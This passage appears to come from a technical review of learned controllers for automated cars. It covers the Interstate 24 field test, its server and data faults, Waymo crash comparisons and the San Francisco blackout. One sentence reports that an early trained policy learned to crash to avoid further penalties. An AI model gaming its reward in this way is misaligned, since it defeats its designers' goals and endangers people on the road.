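Those cars ran copies of the same networks, which had been trained with one automated car at a time rather than as a team. In the simulator, that car followed a recorded human drive, and the 24 simulated drivers behind it used the Intelligent Driver Model. Training with PPO rewarded the car for low fuel use across the whole group, gentle acceleration and staying close to a suggested speed. The first version learned to crash to avoid further penalties. On the road, each car exchanged data with a central server, which suggested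 a target speed, but the cars sent each other no messages.

The deployed controller did not receive the distance to the car ahead. Many of the cars did not make that reading available, and the researchers wanted a controller that would work on as many models as possible. Its main inputs were

- the car's own speed and recent accelerations,
- the target speed and maximum headway from the server,
- a flag for whether any car was within about 80 m ahead,
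- the current settings of the car's adaptive cruise control.

Below 97 km/h, control switched to a second network that also received target speeds for points up to 1 km ahead. The researchers used this network only in congestion because it had slowed all traffic by more than a quarter in simulated free-flowing conditions.

Both networks could change only two settings on the car's factory-fitted cruise control, its maximum speed and its following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). The cruise control accelerated and braked the car, using its own radar to keep the distance. The software also kept the speed setting between 24 km/h below and 8 km/h above the car's average speed over the last second.

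The cruise control acted as a safety layer beneath the policy. It had better information than the policy, and wrong traffic data from the server could not affect its radar measurements. On the first day, the speed setting jumped to 95 km/h whenever a car came to a full stop. The setting is only a maximum, so the cruise control could still hold the car behind a stationary vehicle.

The cruise control also handled commuters who cut in. Three Toyotas used a different controller that commanded acceleration directly and bypassed the car's own safety commands, so the researchers had to build their own protection. Their software treated a sudden jump in the measured gap as a lane change by another driver. If the new gap was safe, the software blended the old and new commands to avoid needless hard braking. In one example, a car cut in 65 m ahead and the blending lasted 2.9 seconds. A fault detector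 that checks whether readings are continuous might have flagged the same jump as a sensor error.

### Late data and a week of faults

The server's main source was INRIX, a commercial service that reports average speeds on stretches of road. Its data were poor observations of a traffic wave. Each reading covered about 800 m of road, averaged all the lanes together, and typically arrived three minutes late, sometimes as much as ten. A wave travelling backwards at 15 km/h moves 750 m in three minutes, so it would appear almost a whole stretch away from its true position.

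To correct for this, the server estimated current speeds from the late data and combined them with the speed and position that each test car reported every second. It then smoothed the result into a profile of target speeds. The cars' reports were prompt and specific to a lane, but they covered only the places where test cars were driving.

Jang and colleagues also list what went wrong each day, and much of it was ordinary software trouble.

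| Day | Cars under learned control | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Server sent only default speeds or none; slow response from the cruise control |
| Tuesday | 8 | Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road |
| Wednesday | More than 80 | Server offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound positions counted as westbound |
| Thursday | More than 80 | Server slow or silent because its calculations kept growing |
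| Friday | 100 | None listed |

The confusion over direction is a real-world case of a perturbed observation. The controller was supposed to work only westbound, where the morning jams form. At first, each car checked whether its latitude had risen since the last satellite reading. In standing traffic, noise could make the latitude appear to fall, and the car then wrongly concluded that it was not heading west. The final version compared each position with a map of the westbound road and determined the direction by a vote over the ten most recent comparisons. Voting helps correct errors from random noise but not from a persistent bias.

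### A measured effect without a comparison

Cameras along 6.8 km of the road tracked every vehicle, recording about 600,000 tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues still could not directly measure how much fuel the automated cars saved, because they had no reliable baseline for traffic without them. Traffic varies too much to compare one day with another, and the only day without the main fleet had bad weather. They instead compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles further back.

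Vehicles closer to an automated car had steadier speeds and burned less fuel per second. On Friday, the researchers also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic, using the determinant of their covariance matrix. It was 10.23 within 300 m of an automated car, 29% lower than the 14.40 measured between 300 and 600 m away.

These results are consistent with a smoothing effect but do not establish one. Vehicles near the automated cars were also slower on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it saves none over the journey. For example, a car burning 1.2 grams a second at 15 m/s uses more fuel per kilometre (80 grams) than one burning 1.5 grams a second at 20 m/s (75 grams). The comparison has more than 2.5 million data points for every 50 m of distance, but they all come from three mornings, so the large sample is little evidence that the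 result would hold on other days.

Lee and colleagues offer an anecdote about one wave on Wednesday, which shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again behind several active ones. Drivers may have switched the automation off where traffic was worst, which would produce a similar pattern. The automation was on 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers' growing comfort and to more reliable traffic information on Thursday, although the fault list above shows that the server failed repeatedly that day.

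In a simulation based on a recording of congestion on I-24, the same controller improved fuel economy by 9.1% with automated cars making up 4% of the traffic. No field measurement confirms or refutes that figure. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday-morning data from the same cameras. This longer baseline would give a future test a much better estimate of normal variation.

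The published measurements cover speed and fuel use, so they provide little evidence of whether commuters took advantage of the larger gaps. The fleet also drove only 22,752 miles in the five days, far too few to measure a crash rate.

### Driverless taxis among unpredictable people

Driverless taxis have covered thousands of times that distance among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who run red lights. Each car pursues its own trip and does not learn to make room for others in return for a shared reward, so the taxis are not cooperating teams in the sense used here. Their record is good evidence about whether an automated car can cope with unpredictable people, but very weak evidence about whether a coordinated group can.

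Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also summarises two comparisons with human drivers, one based on crash reports and one on insurance claims.

| Outcome | Waymo miles | Compared with human drivers in general | Compared with drivers of the newest cars |
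|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% lower | – |
| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 million | 55% lower | – |
| Property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 88% lower | 86% lower |
| Bodily-injury claims | 25.3 million | 92% lower | 90% lower |

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a larger, peer-reviewed successor to the crash-report study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a car depends most on predicting what other drivers will do. This is the best road evidence that automated cars can handle people who behave unexpectedly, but the study covers only a third of the miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025.

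The main criticisms concern the human benchmark. People do not report every minor crash to the police, but American rules require operators of driverless cars to report theirs, so a raw comparison would make the taxis look worse than they are. The researchers correct for this underreporting, so their results depend on the correction. They also have to match the type of road and vehicle, because taxis in a few cities do not face the same conditions as the average American driver.

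Newer cars with automatic braking are a fairer comparison for Waymo than the whole population of cars. In the insurance study, using this benchmark reduces Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points. Because that advantage is so large, even this small change implies that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 15 to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general.

Waymo employees wrote the crash-rate studies, so independent checks would be useful. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method needs no mileage figures, so it can include every company that reports to the American regulator. For example, if intersection crashes fall by 90% while all crashes fall by 60%, intersection crashes might drop from 40% to 10% of the total. The mix is consistent with Kusano and colleagues' results, but it can't show that driverless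 cars crash less overall, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every category would have the same mix as they do.

Deaths are too rare for any of these comparisons to show whether self-driving cars and human drivers have different death rates. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even 200 million miles of human driving would result in only two or three deaths.

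### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding one intersection.

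The cars' software was programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car would occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The staff advise the car but do not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says it could not keep up with the requests, Smart Cities Dive reports.

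So the cars had probably observed the dark signals correctly. The failure came from their shared fallback of asking staff for help. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, then after an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. On an ordinary day, with only a few dark signals, the same fallback would get each car an answer almost at once. Cars that stop to wait also block other cars, which may then need help themselves.

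Correlated failure can arise this way as well as from copies of a network making the same mistake. Asking for help made sense for each car by itself. The problem depends on how many cars ask at once, so testing one car at one dark signal, even thousands of times, would not have revealed it. The Nashville server was a similar single point of failure, but when it went down, each car still had its own cruise control and a person at the wheel.

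Waymo suspended its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves (Mission Local, 2025). Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. The company later announced a software update to give every car more information about regional power cuts. Accounts differ on how much the cars worsened the traffic. In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025), Waymo called the outage and the disabled lights the primary causes of the gridlock, though it had also acknowledged that its stationary cars contributed.

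The suspension also affects the crash comparisons, because a company can take its taxis off the road when conditions become unusual, while many human drivers keep going and their crashes count in the benchmark. One evening barely changes a total of 170 million miles, but the taxis' record contains less driving in such conditions than it would have without the suspension.

### Which methods have left the simulator

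Policies trained on perturbed observations have been tested on physical vehicles, though mostly very small ones. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes two earlier experiments on a scaled-down testbed. In the first, adding noise to a policy's observations and actions during training shortened travel times at a roundabout by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise. In the second, adversarial training did better than random noise.

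The table gives the most realistic test of several other methods covered above.

| Method | Most realistic test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action-change penalty for a team of cars (R-CCMARL) | CARLA simulator | Simulated cameras and traffic |
| Adversarial training with a safety mask (He, Huang and Lv) | One small vehicle | Empty space 8 m square |
| Fault detection and correction (OFT-MARL) | Simulated merge | No human drivers |
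| Voting on messages (Sun, Zheng and colleagues) | Simulated food gathering and stock management | No vehicles |
| Barrier filter that allows for observation error | A Segway and a four-legged robot | No road traffic |
| The same kind of filter with multi-agent learning (Safe-RMM) | CARLA simulator | Scripted human drivers |
| Factory cruise control beneath a learned policy | 97 cars on Interstate 24 | Speed only, with a person steering |

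*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes the use of multi-agent learning to control variable speed limits on Interstate 24. Drivers still decide how to respond to the signs.

The faults on Interstate 24 were accidental, so they don't fill the gap either. Nobody chose their size or timing, or ran the same traffic with and without them. Deliberately feeding false positions to a car among commuters would be hard to justify, but it could be done on a closed track, with trained drivers in the human-driven cars and a second set of sensors to record the true positions. Even a few dozen merges there could show whether a fault detector misclassifies a driver's hard braking as a broken sensor.
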